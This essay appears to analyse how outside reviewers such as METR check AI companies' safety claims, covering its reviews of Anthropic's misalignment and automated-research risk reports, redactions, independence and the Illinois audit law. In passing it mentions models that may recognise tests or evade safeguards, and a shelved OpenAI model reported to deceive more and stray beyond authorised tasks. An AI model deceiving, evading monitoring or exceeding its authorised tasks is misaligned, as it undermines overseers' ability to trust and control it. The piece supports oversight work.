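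- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and severe misalignment that it has missed is either very unlikely or likely to do little harm.
- If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic has considered the right dangers, and deliberate sabotage of a model's training is a low risk.

None of these questions has a yes/no answer, because reviewers have to decide whether the evidence supports words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Anthropic itself lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch errors of reasoning but is weak evidence about whether Claude is misaligned.

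Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not test the models for the review, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change any of the review's conclusions.

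The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

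The reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement. As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it is misaligned and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%. The real increase could be larger, because a more capable model might also evade the safeguards better. A verdict of "low" that depends on limited capabilities may therefore not hold for the next model, and METR published this one three months after the period it covered.

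A compliance audit would probably have missed this. Anthropic had a risk assessment, a monitoring system and a long document explaining both, so an auditor checking that these existed could have recorded that the company complied.

Anthropic appears not to have published a detailed reply to the October review by early December. Five days before the review came out, the company had announced that METR would have much wider access in future.

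### Three reviews, one pattern

METR has reviewed three sections of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. METR (2026) published the first review in May, on the risk that AI could automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and covered the same risk for newer models.

| Review | What METR worked from | View of Anthropic's conclusion | Main reservation |
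|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | The report and other non-public material | Agreed that risk was very low | The evidence was inadequate, especially a staff survey |
| October, misalignment | The internal report only | Agreed that risk was low | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November, automated research | The internal report and extensive non-public data | Agreed that risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

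Each time, METR accepted the conclusion but had serious doubts about something in Anthropic's case. The clearest example is in the May review, where METR objected to Anthropic's survey of how its staff used a model. METR criticized the small sample, the broad answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

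METR found the miscounted answer by comparing the summary of the company's staff survey with the responses. An examiner working from a form could have asked whether the company surveyed its staff and received a truthful yes. A compliance auditor could make the same ordinary comparison, but wouldn't need to if the question were only whether the survey took place.

A reviewer that always ends by agreeing, whatever it thinks of the argument, may be reluctant to offend the company that gives it access. The November review is some evidence against this, since its finding that models may have crossed a warning threshold was unfavourable to Anthropic. Three reviews of one company are too few to settle the question.

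### Access and redactions

METR's access has varied widely. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its reviewers saw internal materials, received written answers and interviewed staff. They had one document for the October review a year later.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff moved in, with company equipment and permission to use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

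The first results came on 5 November, when METR published its review of automated research and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had seen far more evidence than in October, when it had seen little and could publish all of it, but readers now had to trust METR about much of what it had seen.

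Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a better reason than embarrassment or ordinary commercial secrecy, because faster AI development is part of the danger METR was assessing. But it applies to almost any useful information about the subject, and outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic applied it fairly. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so it disclosed far more than US bank examiners do.

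In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra recommends that outside investigators instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other companies can copy methods that work and scientists can judge whether an evaluator is competent or just friendly to the company.

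Cotra is right that auditors need something definite to check, and the Illinois law does not provide it. But waiting for the science to settle would be a mistake, because an auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, even without knowing whether those were the best tests.

To deal with redactions, a second group of reviewers could see the same confidential evidence and say publicly whether they agree with the first. The European Central Bank had its inspectors' draft reports checked in a similar way.

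### Independence, staffing and authority

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he cited the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison fails because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The last objection is the strongest. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and the examiners can lower its rating or order it to fix a weakness. METR can publish its views or leave. Anthropic has made public commitments, and companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so withdrawing access would be embarrassing. But a company in serious trouble might accept that. Examiners with authority can also miss problems, as the OCC did when it failed to spot JPMorgan's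 growing positions in 2012.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic and the Illinois legislators define independence mainly in financial terms, so neither would exclude METR on these grounds. A stricter rule would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to find fault with them, because those people tend to have worked in the same few places.

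Six people is also a small number for a company of Anthropic's size, and other developers need reviewers too. Under the Illinois bill, an auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could meet that requirement by hiring a few such experts, possibly from the same small pool METR draws on.

Judgments from different reviewers are hard to compare. If METR calls the risk at Anthropic "low" and another group calls the risk at a competitor "moderate", a reader can't tell whether the companies differ or the reviewers do. Comparison is easier when one reviewer assesses several companies together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI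 company Hugging Face, has similarly argued that repeatable tests and expert evaluators matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. But participation in METR's exercise was voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could have stayed out.

Illinois auditors will have a legal right to see a company's evidence, but they will have only a narrow question to answer. METR's reviews address a broad question but depend on the company's permission. A legislature could give auditors both legal access and a broad question by requiring them to judge whether the company's tests were good enough and to repeat some of them.

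### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

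Supervisors hope a test will do this. OpenAI had much to gain from a good result, but the result was bad, and the company did not release the model. The 2011 bank guidance also recommended this kind of actual instance as evidence.

But OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as falling short. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed badly or narrowly, or whether earlier models would have failed the same tests. They also can't tell from one shelved model how many doubtful ones the company released. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra on questions it couldn't answer, so a model can meet OpenAI's release standards and still be less honest than its predecessor in one respect.

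An auditor could learn much more from OpenAI's records. If OpenAI wrote its alignment tests and pass marks into its published framework, an Illinois auditor could compare the last five models' scores with the pass marks and see which models OpenAI released. The law would then discourage OpenAI from ignoring a bad result, but it doesn't require OpenAI to include the pass marks in the framework.
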